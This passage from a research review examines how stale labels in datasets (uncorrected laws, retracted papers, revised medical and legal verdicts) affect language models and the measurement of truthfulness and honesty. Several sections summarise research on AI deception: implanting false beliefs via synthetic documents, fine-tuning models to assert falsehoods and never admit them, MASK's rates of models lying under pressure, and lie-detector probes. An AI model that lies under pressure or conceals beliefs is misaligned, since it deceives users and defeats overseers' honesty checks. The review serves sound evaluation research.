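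In a second test, Gracia gave the same models both versions and asked which one applies. They chose the corrected text 53.4 percent of the time, and telling them which law the text came from made no difference. The four larger models picked whichever passage came second in 82 to 95 percent of cases. When Gracia then labelled each passage with its date and marked it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose the corrected version in 99 to 100 percent of cases, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, in 65 percent.

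This test was easy because the labels nearly gave away the answer. The result is still useful because the larger models nearly always follow such a label, and a company could add labels to the documents its system retrieves without retraining anything. The test does not show whether the models had read both versions in training and could not tell them apart, or had read neither.

Gracia tested whether training on uncorrected laws makes a model favor the errors, meaning that it assigns them higher probability than the corrections. The test compared an older general model, which learns by filling in hidden words, with the same model after further training on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources. Gracia used the published and corrected versions of 1,602 passages and expected the legal model to favor the error at least five percentage points more often. It favored the error in 53.0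 percent of pairs, compared with 54.6 percent for the general model, a difference that could easily be chance. On a secondary measure, the legal model favored the errors significantly less often.

The only experiment that looked for a link between the uncorrected laws and a model's behaviour found none. Gracia concludes that the study does not show the models' answers come from the datasets it measured. A link may still exist in larger models, or for errors that appear many times in the training text.

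Gracia is a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring instrument used in the study and has filed patent applications, so the company would benefit from a finding that outdated text is a serious problem. But Gracia wrote down the methods and predictions beforehand, and reports the null result, the predictions that proved wrong and six failed checks. A bigger weakness is that Claude wrote the questions, classified the corrections and judged the answers. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review the classification of serious errors, but used two other AI systems instead. The only human reviewer was a law student, who checked a small selection of examples.

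### Asking models about retracted papers

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested models on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract, with no internet access, and asked whether the journal had retracted the article.

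GPT OSS 120B described 82 percent of the papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84 percent, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88 percent. The papers were famous cases, so results would presumably be worse for ordinary retracted papers.

The models had learned something about a few of the papers. All three correctly identified the same 14 retractions. If each had guessed independently at its own rate, all three would have correctly identified the same retraction only about once in every two rounds of the test. But when they recognised a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a well-known paper on superconductivity partly to fabricated data. The journal's notice said that the paper misdescribed the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

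Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. Given titles and abstracts, the models falsely called an article retracted 28 times and answered correctly 48,803 times. Given full texts, they made 55 false claims, some with an invented retraction notice. Thelwall excluded nearly half of the full-text responses because they were missing or in the wrong format.

A model that always answers "no" never raises a false alarm, so the low rate of false alarms is weak evidence that the models can recognize retracted papers. "No" is also a sensible default, since journals retract only about one paper in a thousand. Many of the wrong answers included the explanation that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. The model had apparently treated the question as a reading task, so a different prompt might have revealed more of what it had learned. The test also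 doesn't show how often the models repeat the papers' findings, because Thelwall did not ask about them.

The models would be bad at identifying which papers deserve retraction. When Thelwall asked them whether the ordinary articles contained clear errors in their methods, the share of yes answers ranged from 58 to almost 100 percent, depending on the model and the journal, and Gemma 3's answer was yes for nearly every article.

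In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most-cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted ones. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. A tool passed only if it handled all five questions correctly.

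| Tool | Papers handled correctly, out of 15 | Papers mentioned without a warning in topic overviews |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three lowest-scoring tools are products made for researchers, which is worrying because their users are the people most likely to cite what they find. With only 15 papers, though, the differences among the general tools could be chance. The scoring was also strict, giving no credit to a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that the journal had retracted it. The test was lenient in one respect, because asking why a journal retracted a paper reveals the retraction.

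Labenbacher and colleagues asked every question twice, and the answer from Consensus changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 19 of 75 questions. Some of the tools tested search the web or a database of papers, so their mistakes can come from the search as well as from training. The study is therefore good evidence of what users of free tools saw in mid-2025, but little evidence of what the underlying models had learned.

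### Medical advice that changed

For medicine, the 512 questions that Vladika and colleagues drew from revised Cochrane reviews, part of their MedRevQA collection, each have both an old and a new verdict. Six of the eight models they tested scored higher against the outdated labels than against the latest ones:

| Model | F1 with old labels | F1 with latest labels | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
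| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4 percent |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2 percent |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4 percent |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6 percent |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0 percent |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3 percent |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1 percent |

Vladika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had memorised outdated medicine. But a general preference for one of the three possible answers could produce the same pattern. When Cochrane changes a verdict, it most often moves from "not enough information" to a definite conclusion. Of the 512 old labels, 237 were "not enough information", compared with 160 of the latest ones. A model with no medical knowledge that always answered "not enough information" would get an F1 score of 21.1 with the old labels and 15.9 with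 the latest. One that always answered "supported" would get 15.3 and 20.1. A preference for one answer can therefore make a model look outdated or current by about five points, which is more than most of the differences in the table.

OLMo 2 is the most informative model in the table because its developers published its training text. Vladika and colleagues searched this text for the titles of the Cochrane reviews and found that older reviews appeared more often, since websites and later papers had had more time to mention them. Even so, OLMo 2 scored higher with the latest labels and gave the fewest outdated answers of the eight models. This is only one model, but its results are a reason not to assume that a model repeats whichever version it read most often.

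OLMo 2's training text also includes peS2o, where Gracia found the retracted papers. OLMo 2 would be a natural choice for testing whether those papers affect a model's answers, but neither Gracia nor Thelwall tested it.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used a better design for separating outdated knowledge from guessing. They found 721 changes between older and newer versions of medical guidelines and wrote a multiple-choice question about each one. The options were the current advice, the old advice, two plausible answers that had never been in either version, and "I don't know". Four of the models they tested gave these answers:

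| Model | Current advice | Old advice | Either of the two wrong options | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 percent | 15.1 percent | 2.9 percent | 2.5 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 percent | 16.9 percent | 3.1 percent | 0 percent |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 percent | 7.6 percent | 1.7 percent | 36.7 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 percent | 25.3 percent | 14.0 percent | 5.6 percent |

GPT-5 chose the old advice five times as often as the two invented wrong options combined. If its mistakes had been random, it would have chosen those two options about twice as often as the old advice. Some of this difference may be because old advice resembles the current advice more closely than an invented option does. This is still the clearest evidence here that models repeat superseded verdicts, though it is equally clear evidence that the stronger models usually don't.

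The models were less accurate on newer guidelines. The decline was gradual and began well before the models' training data ended, so missing text from the final year cannot explain it. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidelines appear less often in the training text than older, widely cited ones.

They also changed the questions to ask what an earlier guideline had recommended, naming its year. The models' accuracy was only 25 to 54 percent of what it was for current advice, which suggests that they weren't simply repeating outdated advice. In another test, the researchers varied the year in the question from 2000 to 2026 and checked whether the model switched from the old advice to the new in the right year. GPT-5 did so in 3.6 percent of cases, and in 78 percent its answers went back and forth without a clear pattern. The models seem to have learned many recommendations without learning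 when each one applied. Many models would therefore get a benchmark question wrong even if it included a reference time.

Search tools helped only sometimes. GPT-5 gained 5.6 percentage points on current advice and 14.1 on historical advice with one set of tools, but lost about three points on current advice with another. In one failure, the tools had found the right guideline along with conflicting documents.

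*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* tests whether models can update a medical recommendation once the new evidence has been found. The researchers extracted 1,709 revised recommendations from the guideline collection that Guan and colleagues had built. They gave each model the old recommendation and the evidence from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models, recognised the change in 98.0 percent of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6 percent, but included the whole revision in only 77.9 percent. For Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers examined in more detail, the figures were 90.8, 80.2 and 58.5 percent.

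Qwen3-4B fell short more often by leaving out a condition or misstating the strength of the recommendation than by keeping outdated content, which appeared in 5.9 percent of its answers. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence lowered that share to 4.3 percent but had no clear effect on how often it included the whole revision.

Another AI model, GPT-5, scored all 1,709 revisions. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and were slightly stricter, finding the revision complete in 52 percent, compared with 57 percent for GPT-5. They judged 61 of the 144 incomplete answers clinically wrong. Such an answer could harm a patient even though the right guideline was in the model's input.

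### Overruled cases and amended laws

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on the 236 entries in the official list of overruled US Supreme Court decisions. They gave each model the full text of the later ruling, in which the court says it is overruling an earlier one, and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for 73 percent of the rulings, GPT-5 for 71 percent, and Qwen3 for 2 percent. For *Payne v. Tennessee*, which overruled two decisions, a model that named only one got no credit.

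The models did surprisingly poorly on a simpler question. They were given the later ruling and the name of the earlier case, and had to say whether the ruling had overruled that case. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 said no in 55 of 236 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" in 131. When the researchers swapped the two cases, so that an older decision would have had to overrule a later one, both models correctly said no every time, but that question can be answered from the dates alone.

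GPT-5 found the overruled case in 82 percent of rulings since 1954 but in only 35 percent of those from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the older legal language, which is rarer in training data. However, the earliest group had just 17 rulings. Length may also have been a problem, because the longest ruling has more than 116,000 words, which is probably more than GPT-5 could process at once.

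The prompt always included the ruling with the answer, so the experiment does not show whether a model would treat an overruled case as good law if a lawyer asked about it without supplying the later ruling.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It reports a test of ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity on 60 questions about Indian contract law. The chatbots answered 80 to 100 percent correctly on two groups of questions about long-settled rules. On ten questions about a law amended in 2018 and related newer cases, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The errors tended to follow the pre-amendment law, which fits the idea that the models had learned more from older material. But the newer questions may have been harder, and with only ten of them, one answer changes a score by ten percentage points.

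Programs that predict court judgments normally learn from past cases and their outcomes, so a change in the law can make much of their training data out of date at once. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) altered laws in 31 ways, such as widening their scope or changing the penalty, and checked whether the predictions changed as they should. The programs were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but weak when the new law required a different one. Large language models adapted better than the other programs only when the change concerned the penalty. One would expect weak results on changed outcomes if the programs had learned the old outcomes too well, but the study also found signs that they were matching keywords instead of applying the law.

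### Training on wrong labels

To show that stale labels cause outdated answers, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on the old verdicts and another on the updated ones, then compare the results. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The closest experiments use labels that were wrong from the start, and usually far more wrong labels than a dataset of real verdicts would contain.

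Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 examples about finance, health, law or programming. Either 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the examples were correct. Performance rose steeply between 10 and 25 percent correct in every field except programming, where it rose more gradually. When at least 50 percent of the examples were correct, the models performed much more reliably, but rarely as well as GPT-4o without the extra training.

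The effect of small amounts of incorrect data is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract says that 10 to 25 percent incorrect data "dramatically degrade" performance in the field, while its results section calls the effects of the same amounts insignificant. The comparison with ordinary GPT-4o cannot settle this, because Ouyang and colleagues plotted that model as the case with 100 percent correct data even though it had not been fine-tuned. Some of the loss they attribute to wrong answers could come from the fine-tuning itself.

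Even the smallest dose, 10 percent, is about 50 times the rate at which European fact-checkers publish verdict changes. At that rate, 2 per 1,000, LIAR's 10,269 training statements would include about 20 stale labels. A 10 percent dose is closer to realistic for medicine, where a dataset that kept superseded Cochrane conclusions would have about 3.7 percent stale labels.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) includes a test with real human labeling mistakes. Three models learned to sort 50,000 news articles into four topics from labels that were right only 62.2 percent of the time. They reached 67.5 to 69.9 percent accuracy on a separate test set, so they had corrected some of the mistakes by learning from the articles as a whole. They had also learned many of the mistakes, since models trained on the original labels usually get more than 90 percent on this task.

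*Testing the Robustness of a BiLSTM-based Structural Story Classifier* (2022) is the experiment closest in subject to fact-checking. It flipped the labels "real" and "fake" on 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the articles used to train a fake-news detector. At 50 percent the labels contain no information, and at 100 percent they train the detector to call fake stories real. Only the 25 percent version resembles a dataset that anyone would want to use, and its rate is still more than 100 times the European rate.

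Random flips are also a poor stand-in for stale labels. Suppose a share p of the articles of a certain kind are fake, and someone flips each label with probability e. The share labelled fake is then

p·(1 − e) + (1 − p)·e

If p is above one half and e is below one half, the share of articles labeled "fake" is also above one half. A program that predicts the more common label will therefore make the same predictions as before, provided it has enough articles to learn from. For example, with p at 90 percent and e at 25 percent, 70 percent of the articles still have the label "fake".

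Stale labels tend to cluster by subject. If a dataset has five versions of the claim that the coronavirus came from a laboratory, and a fact-checker later withdraws all five ratings, every label on that subject is stale, and the model has no correct examples to outweigh them. It could learn the old verdict from a handful of such labels while its average accuracy hardly changes, so an experiment that measures only average accuracy would miss the error.

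### Whether a warning in the training text would help

Gracia suggests that dataset builders link every corrected document to its correction, so that developers can remove, replace or flag the old text. Removing or replacing it would keep the model from learning the error from that document. Flagging is less certain to work, because the side-by-side test put the label in the prompt, and Gracia did not test labels in training data.

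An experiment in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on flagging. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of artificial documents that presented a false statement as true. One such statement was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval from the US regulator. The approval was actually controversial, and the drug later left the market. The researchers then tested whether the model repeated the falsehood, used it in related tasks and defended it when challenged.

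Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of some versions of the documents, saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer warning also listed which parts were false. The warnings reduced the model's belief in blatantly false claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on what it learned from plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the warning and recognised that the documents were false.

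A retraction notice at the top of a paper is a very similar warning, and most retracted findings are plausible enough that a journal published them. A model might therefore heed the notice when the paper is in its prompt, as in Gracia's test, and still learn the finding if it is trained on the same paper.

Slocum and colleagues, however, normally used 40,000 documents for each falsehood, and the model usually began to accept it with 2,000 to 10,000. A typical retracted paper appears in far fewer texts, and other papers may contradict it. But a famous one like Wakefield's study has prompted thousands of texts, many of which discuss the retraction. The experiment gave the model no texts stating the real facts, so it cannot show whether such corrections would outweigh the original claim.

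Changing the names of the people and institutions in the documents to more or less credible ones made no clear difference either. If that holds for ordinary training, a model won't give a correction extra weight because a respected journal issued it. The correction's effect would depend on how often and how consistently the training text repeats the corrected version.

Training a model on an outdated answer could also have side effects if the model has already learned the current one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports on versions of Qwen 3.6-27B fine-tuned to assert various false facts. All the versions gave the false answer, but those that still assigned a higher probability to the true fact tended to be more misaligned, meaning that they behaved harmfully or deceptively outside the subject of the training. This is a correlation across a set of facts, with one exception involving Pluto. The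 training also instructed the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, which is much more forceful than including a few outdated labels in a large dataset.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because Vladika and colleagues have already published old and current labels for the same 512 questions. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of OLMo 2 on the old labels and another on the current ones, then ask both copies the questions in different words. A third copy, fine-tuned on the current labels with as many random errors added as there are outdated labels in the old set, would show whether outdated labels do more harm than other wrong ones. With 512 questions, a difference of more than about six percentage points between two copies would be unlikely to arise by chance.

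## Stale labels and the measurement of honesty

Researchers sometimes use truthfulness tests to judge a model's honesty. If the labels are stale, such a test can penalise a model for saying what it believes.

### Four models and a withdrawn rating

Suppose a test includes Li-Meng Yan's claim that a laboratory created the coronavirus. The test's builder copied PolitiFact's "false" label before PolitiFact withdrew that rating and called the claim disputed. A model can answer "true", "false" or "disputed", and only "false" earns a point. Two models believe the claim is false, and two believe it is disputed. In each pair, one model gives the answer it believes and the other gives the answer that the other pair believes.

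| Model | Believes | Says | Honest? | Points with the old label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, outdated | False | "False" | Yes | 1 |
| Dishonest, outdated | False | "Disputed" | No | 0 |
| Honest, updated | Disputed | "Disputed" | Yes | 0 |
| Dishonest, updated | Disputed | "False" | No | 1 |

One honest model and one dishonest model both get the point, so the score on this item doesn't measure honesty. The honest, updated model loses the point for correctly describing PolitiFact's current position. If the test allowed only "true" and "false", that model could not give its real answer.

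Updating the label to "disputed" would give a point to the honest, updated model, but also to the dishonest, outdated one. A test that compares answers with labels can measure truthfulness if the labels are current. To measure honesty, researchers also need to find out what the model believes.

### TruthfulQA's answer key

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The researchers wrote the questions and the true and false reference answers, and gave a source for each question. Of eight sourced examples in the paper, six cite Wikipedia, one the Cleveland Clinic and one *National Geographic*. The labels are therefore more often the researchers' own judgments, supported by public reference pages, than copies of a formal verdict.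 They can still go out of date. For example, the answer to a question about which relatives you may not marry in California could change if the state changed its law.

Two outsiders checked the answer key. One chose between a true and a false answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7 percent. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6 percent of those answers false. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes. Even so, the rate of disagreement with the original key was close to the 7.2 percent of labels that Jiang and colleagues later found to be outdated.

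TruthfulQA treats an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" and "No comment" count as truthful, though not as informative. A model that had learned of a dispute could avoid a penalty by declining to answer. Saying "scientists dispute this" is riskier because it is an assertion, which a grader could mark false if the answer key lists the matter as settled.

An automated grader might be especially likely to apply outdated labels. Lin and colleagues trained one, GPT-judge, on about 22,400 answers marked true or false, including their own reference answers. It agreed with human graders 90 to 96 percent of the time in their main tests, but it tended to misjudge qualified answers. Because it was trained on the reference answers, someone who corrected an outdated one would also have to retrain the grader, or it might keep applying the old answer.

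The best-known revision of TruthfulQA changed its format. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were paraphrases of each other, so a model could look for the odd one out. The benchmark's creators then released a version with one true and one false answer per question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports very similar performance on the old and new versions and concludes that past results are probably valid.

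The announcement's main evidence is that nearly all models scored higher with two options, whereas a model that picked the odd one out should have scored higher with more. This is a weak check because guessing alone scores 50 percent with two options and only about 17 to 20 percent with five or six. The announcement also doesn't mention replacing outdated answers. The best evidence on the effect of changed answers is still the rescoring by Jiang and colleagues.

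In 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful, and the best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human. By January 2025, the most capable models often had the highest scores. The announcement attributes this partly to training that targets truthfulness and partly to background knowledge. A high score therefore depends on both knowledge and a tendency to answer truthfully, and we can't tell from the score alone which of these a weaker model lacks.

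### Asking for the belief separately

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often mistake truthfulness tests for honesty tests. They built 1,500 items to measure the two separately. Each item concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. The researchers also ask for the fact three times in separate neutral prompts, and for yes-or-no items they add two indirect questions to check whether the answers are consistent.

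Another language model reads the tested model's replies and extracts what the tested model said under pressure (S) and what it believes (B). The tested model lied if S and B differ, and it is accurate if B matches the label. If an institution reverses a verdict and the label becomes stale, the accuracy score will be wrong, but comparing S and B will still identify the lie because that comparison does not use the label.

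The paper gives these results for models from early 2025 and before:

| Model | Clearly honest | Lied | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 percent | 26.6 percent | 82.2 percent |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 percent | 44.5 percent | 78.6 percent |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 percent | 63.0 percent | 72.5 percent |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 percent | 13.1 percent | 23.0 percent |

Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (-0.60). The honesty score is 100 percent minus the share of lies, so being evasive or having no consistent belief also raises a model's score. Llama 3.2 1B therefore has the best honesty score in the paper, 86.9 percent, although it was clearly honest on only about one item in seven. When Ren and colleagues excluded items on which a model had no belief, the link between computing power and dishonesty weakened but did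 not disappear.

The same rule would also cause errors when a rating has been withdrawn. Suppose MASK asked the four models whether a laboratory created the coronavirus. The honest, outdated model would say no both times and count as honest. The dishonest, outdated model would believe "no" but say "disputed", which MASK would probably record as evasion. Both updated models would answer the neutral question with "disputed", which is neither yes nor no, so MASK would probably record that they had no belief. It would then find no lies, although two of the four models were dishonest.

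Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding subjective or widely debated questions and filtering out false claims that depend on ambiguous or newly discovered information. This makes the scores more reliable but limits them to measuring honesty about settled facts.

Labels also affect MASK indirectly, because each pressure prompt pushes the model toward a statement that is false according to the label. If the label is stale, that statement may now be true. An updated model can then make the statement honestly, so it passes without having been pressured to lie. A stale label would therefore help an updated model here, although it would usually hurt one on a truthfulness test. The effect on the honesty score can't exceed the share of items affected this way.

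The labels came mostly from language models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gave an answer, and a person searched Google only when the models disagreed. Two models trained on similar text could easily agree on an outdated answer. But the lead researchers reviewed nearly every item by hand, and many statements include a year, which serves as a reference time. The paper reports accuracy against only one set of labels, so it doesn't show how much correcting the labels would change the results.

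Misread answers are probably a larger source of error in MASK than stale labels. In a check of 150 examples, the automated pipeline's verdicts matched human judgments about lying 86.4 percent of the time. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its replies matched the pipeline's verdicts in 83.6 percent of cases.

### Truth probes and lie detectors

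Other researchers look for a model's beliefs in its internal states. As a language model processes a statement, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A truth probe is a small program that learns to predict from these numbers whether the statement is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to run labelled statements through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to reproduce the labels.

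*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical version. If h is the list of activations at the end of a statement and m is the average over all statements, the probe calculates

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h − m)))

Training adjusts the weights w until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The researchers train on 70 percent of the statements and test on the other 30 percent.

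Unlike MASK's honesty score, a truth probe is trained on labels. People interpret its output as the model's belief, which makes sense only if the model's beliefs match the labels. That is a safe assumption for a statement like "The city of Paris is in France", but not for Yan's claim. An updated model's activations might represent the claim as disputed while the label trains the probe to classify it as false.

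A few stale labels among thousands of simple facts would probably change w very little. They matter more when researchers test the finished probe on claims with changed verdicts. If the probe correctly detects that a model has learned the new verdict, a stale label will cause this result to be scored as an error.

Lie detectors use labels in different ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes. One learns directly from true and false statements. Another pairs each of a set of true scientific statements with an instruction to be honest and with an opposing instruction, and finds the difference in activations. A third learns from the model's replies, labelled honest or deceptive. In the second design, the statements need to be true only so that the instructions make sense, and a stale statement would weaken the contrast without reversing it. The third design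 depends on how the researchers decided that a reply was deceptive. If they compared it with a frozen label, the reply of the honest, updated model from the table would be labelled deceptive.

Even with perfect labels, it is unclear whether probes detect belief. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that existing probes fail to generalise and are unlikely to measure what a model believes. It also points out that if a probe is trained only where a model answers truthfully, the correct answer and the model's intended answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. Slocum and colleagues found that their probes often favoured implanted falsehoods in multiple-choice questions. But the probes also favoured those falsehoods in the original model, which had never learned them, so the question format may have caused the result.

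Claims with changed verdicts could help with this problem because the label, the truth, the model's belief and the most common statement in its training text can differ for them, whereas for most simple facts all four are the same. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes close to testing such claims by applying truth probes to statements that people believed in an earlier era. The researchers warn that the probes may track how plausible a statement is. But they also trained a probe to separate the era's beliefs from statements that were false even by its standards, and this probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's. This suggests that a model can represent "people once believed this" separately from "this is true".

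A probe with two outcomes also has no label for a disputed claim. A probability near 50 percent could mean that the model represents the claim as unsettled, or that the probe doesn't work on that kind of sentence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", and distinguishes the labels in a dataset from those the model would assign, so a mismatch between the two doesn't automatically count as a model error.

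### An overruled abortion standard

Some wrong answers used to be correct. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still controls constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. The Supreme Court adopted that test in 1992 and overruled it in *Dobbs* in 2022. Answering "yes" and citing *Casey* would therefore be wrong, even though the case is real and relevant and the answer accurately describes a former legal standard.

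Another of their questions asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Court's same-sex marriage decision. Ginsburg joined the majority, so any explanation of her dissent is false whatever the date. A benchmark that marks both this explanation and the *Casey* answer "incorrect" doesn't distinguish an invention from an outdated truth. The two errors probably have different causes, since a model could learn the *Casey* answer from accurate text written before 2022 and may be entirely honest in giving it.

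Taranukhin and Shwartz want each test item to record the date of analysis and the sources then in force. When the law changes, the old item can stay in the benchmark as a question about the earlier date, and the builder adds a new item for the current one. They also propose the label "unsettled" for questions on which valid authorities conflict. A model would get credit for pointing out the conflict and lose credit for presenting one side as settled law, so the honest, updated model would get its point for answering "disputed".

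Their own test was a small demonstration that used six questions, three handwritten answers to each, and no real model. It shows that people can apply the labels, but not how often models give outdated answers. They estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

### Deference to legal authority

A model that repeats an outdated rule may have taken it from a document in its prompt. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) tests how easily this happens, using 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered without documents, with the correct documents, and with documents altered in details such as the date a law took effect. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading text. The paper also includes a similar test on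 medical exam questions for comparison.

| Model | Subject | No documents | Correct documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Law | 62.6 percent | 92.5 percent | 13.4 percent |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Medicine | 84.1 percent | 86.4 percent | 54.8 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Law | 70.5 percent | 97.5 percent | 14.0 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Medicine | 86.9 percent | 89.7 percent | 18.8 percent |
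| Llama 3.1 8B | Law | 46.7 percent | 68.0 percent | 31.8 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 62.6 percent | 63.7 percent | 11.9 percent |

GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so they were following the misleading legal documents. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are especially fragile in law, where truth depends on which authority is in force. Their results clearly support this for the two GPT-OSS models, but four of the seven models, including Llama, did worse with misleading medical documents than with misleading legal ones.

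The paper calls this behaviour sycophancy, which suggests that the models abandon what they know to agree with the document. Its accuracy scores can't establish that, because the researchers did not ask separately what the models believed. A model that reads an altered date in an official-looking text may accept it, in which case its wrong answer is honest. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that offer "new evidence" from MASK for this reason. A legal assistant that retrieves an overruled decision could likewise give an outdated answer in good faith, and a lie detector should not flag that answer.

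### Who decides what is true

Penalising models for false statements requires someone to decide which statements are false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. It also proposes institutions to certify systems before release and others to judge disputed statements afterwards.

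They prefer truthfulness to honesty as the main standard because it is hard to tell what an AI system believes. An honesty rule could also backfire. If training rewards a model for making a false statement and for saying only what it believes, the easiest way to satisfy both is to believe the falsehood. The model would then pass every honesty check, like the honest, outdated model in the table.

MASK partly answers the first objection. Ren and colleagues treat an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when not under pressure, and larger models passed their consistency checks more often. MASK does not answer the second objection, because a model that faithfully reported false beliefs would get a perfect honesty score. MASK's separate accuracy score would show that the beliefs were false, but only if the labels were correct.

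*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) criticises truthfulness standards. Many statements are vague or subjective, or concern questions without a consensus answer. If the judges are biased, training on their verdicts could teach a model to please or even deceive them. Stale labels could have a similar effect even with unbiased judges, since a model that knows a verdict has been revised is marked correct if it dishonestly gives the old answer it expects the judge to want.

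Wachter et al (2024) propose a legal duty to tell the truth for providers of language models. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Sandra Wachter says the approach would redirect development towards "public governance of truth in LLMs". Such a duty would make correcting old verdicts more urgent, because an outdated verdict could have legal consequences.

Evans and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warn that political interests could capture the judging institutions, or that early judgments could harden into dogma. In one route they describe, an institution approves an AI judge on the basis of its earlier verdicts, and the judge then carries the old mistakes into new cases. GPT-judge, with its built-in answer key, is a small example of how that could happen.

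They propose several safeguards. Judges should mark many decisions as provisional and keep re-evaluating them, even if no new case comes up. If a penalised statement later turns out to be true, judges should remove or reverse the penalty where feasible. They should also rely on evidence more than on precedent. A system should be free to contradict the official view if it says it is doing so. Negligence would depend on what the system could have known at the time, so a system would not be at fault for repeating a verdict that an institution withdrew the next day.

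These rules work well for a court but are harder to apply to a dataset. Re-evaluation requires dates and links that many datasets lack. A fine or a benchmark score is easy to reverse, but if developers have already trained a model on the old label, they would have to retrain it, and that might not remove everything it learned. Allowing caveated dissent would protect a model that answers "disputed", but only if the test accepts that answer.

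### Whether revisions are too rare to matter

The simplest objection is that very few items are affected. At the European rate of about 2 published verdict changes per 1,000 fact-checks, a test the size of TruthfulQA would have one or two stale labels from revised verdicts. That is too few to change which of the two models ranks higher in the earlier worked example.

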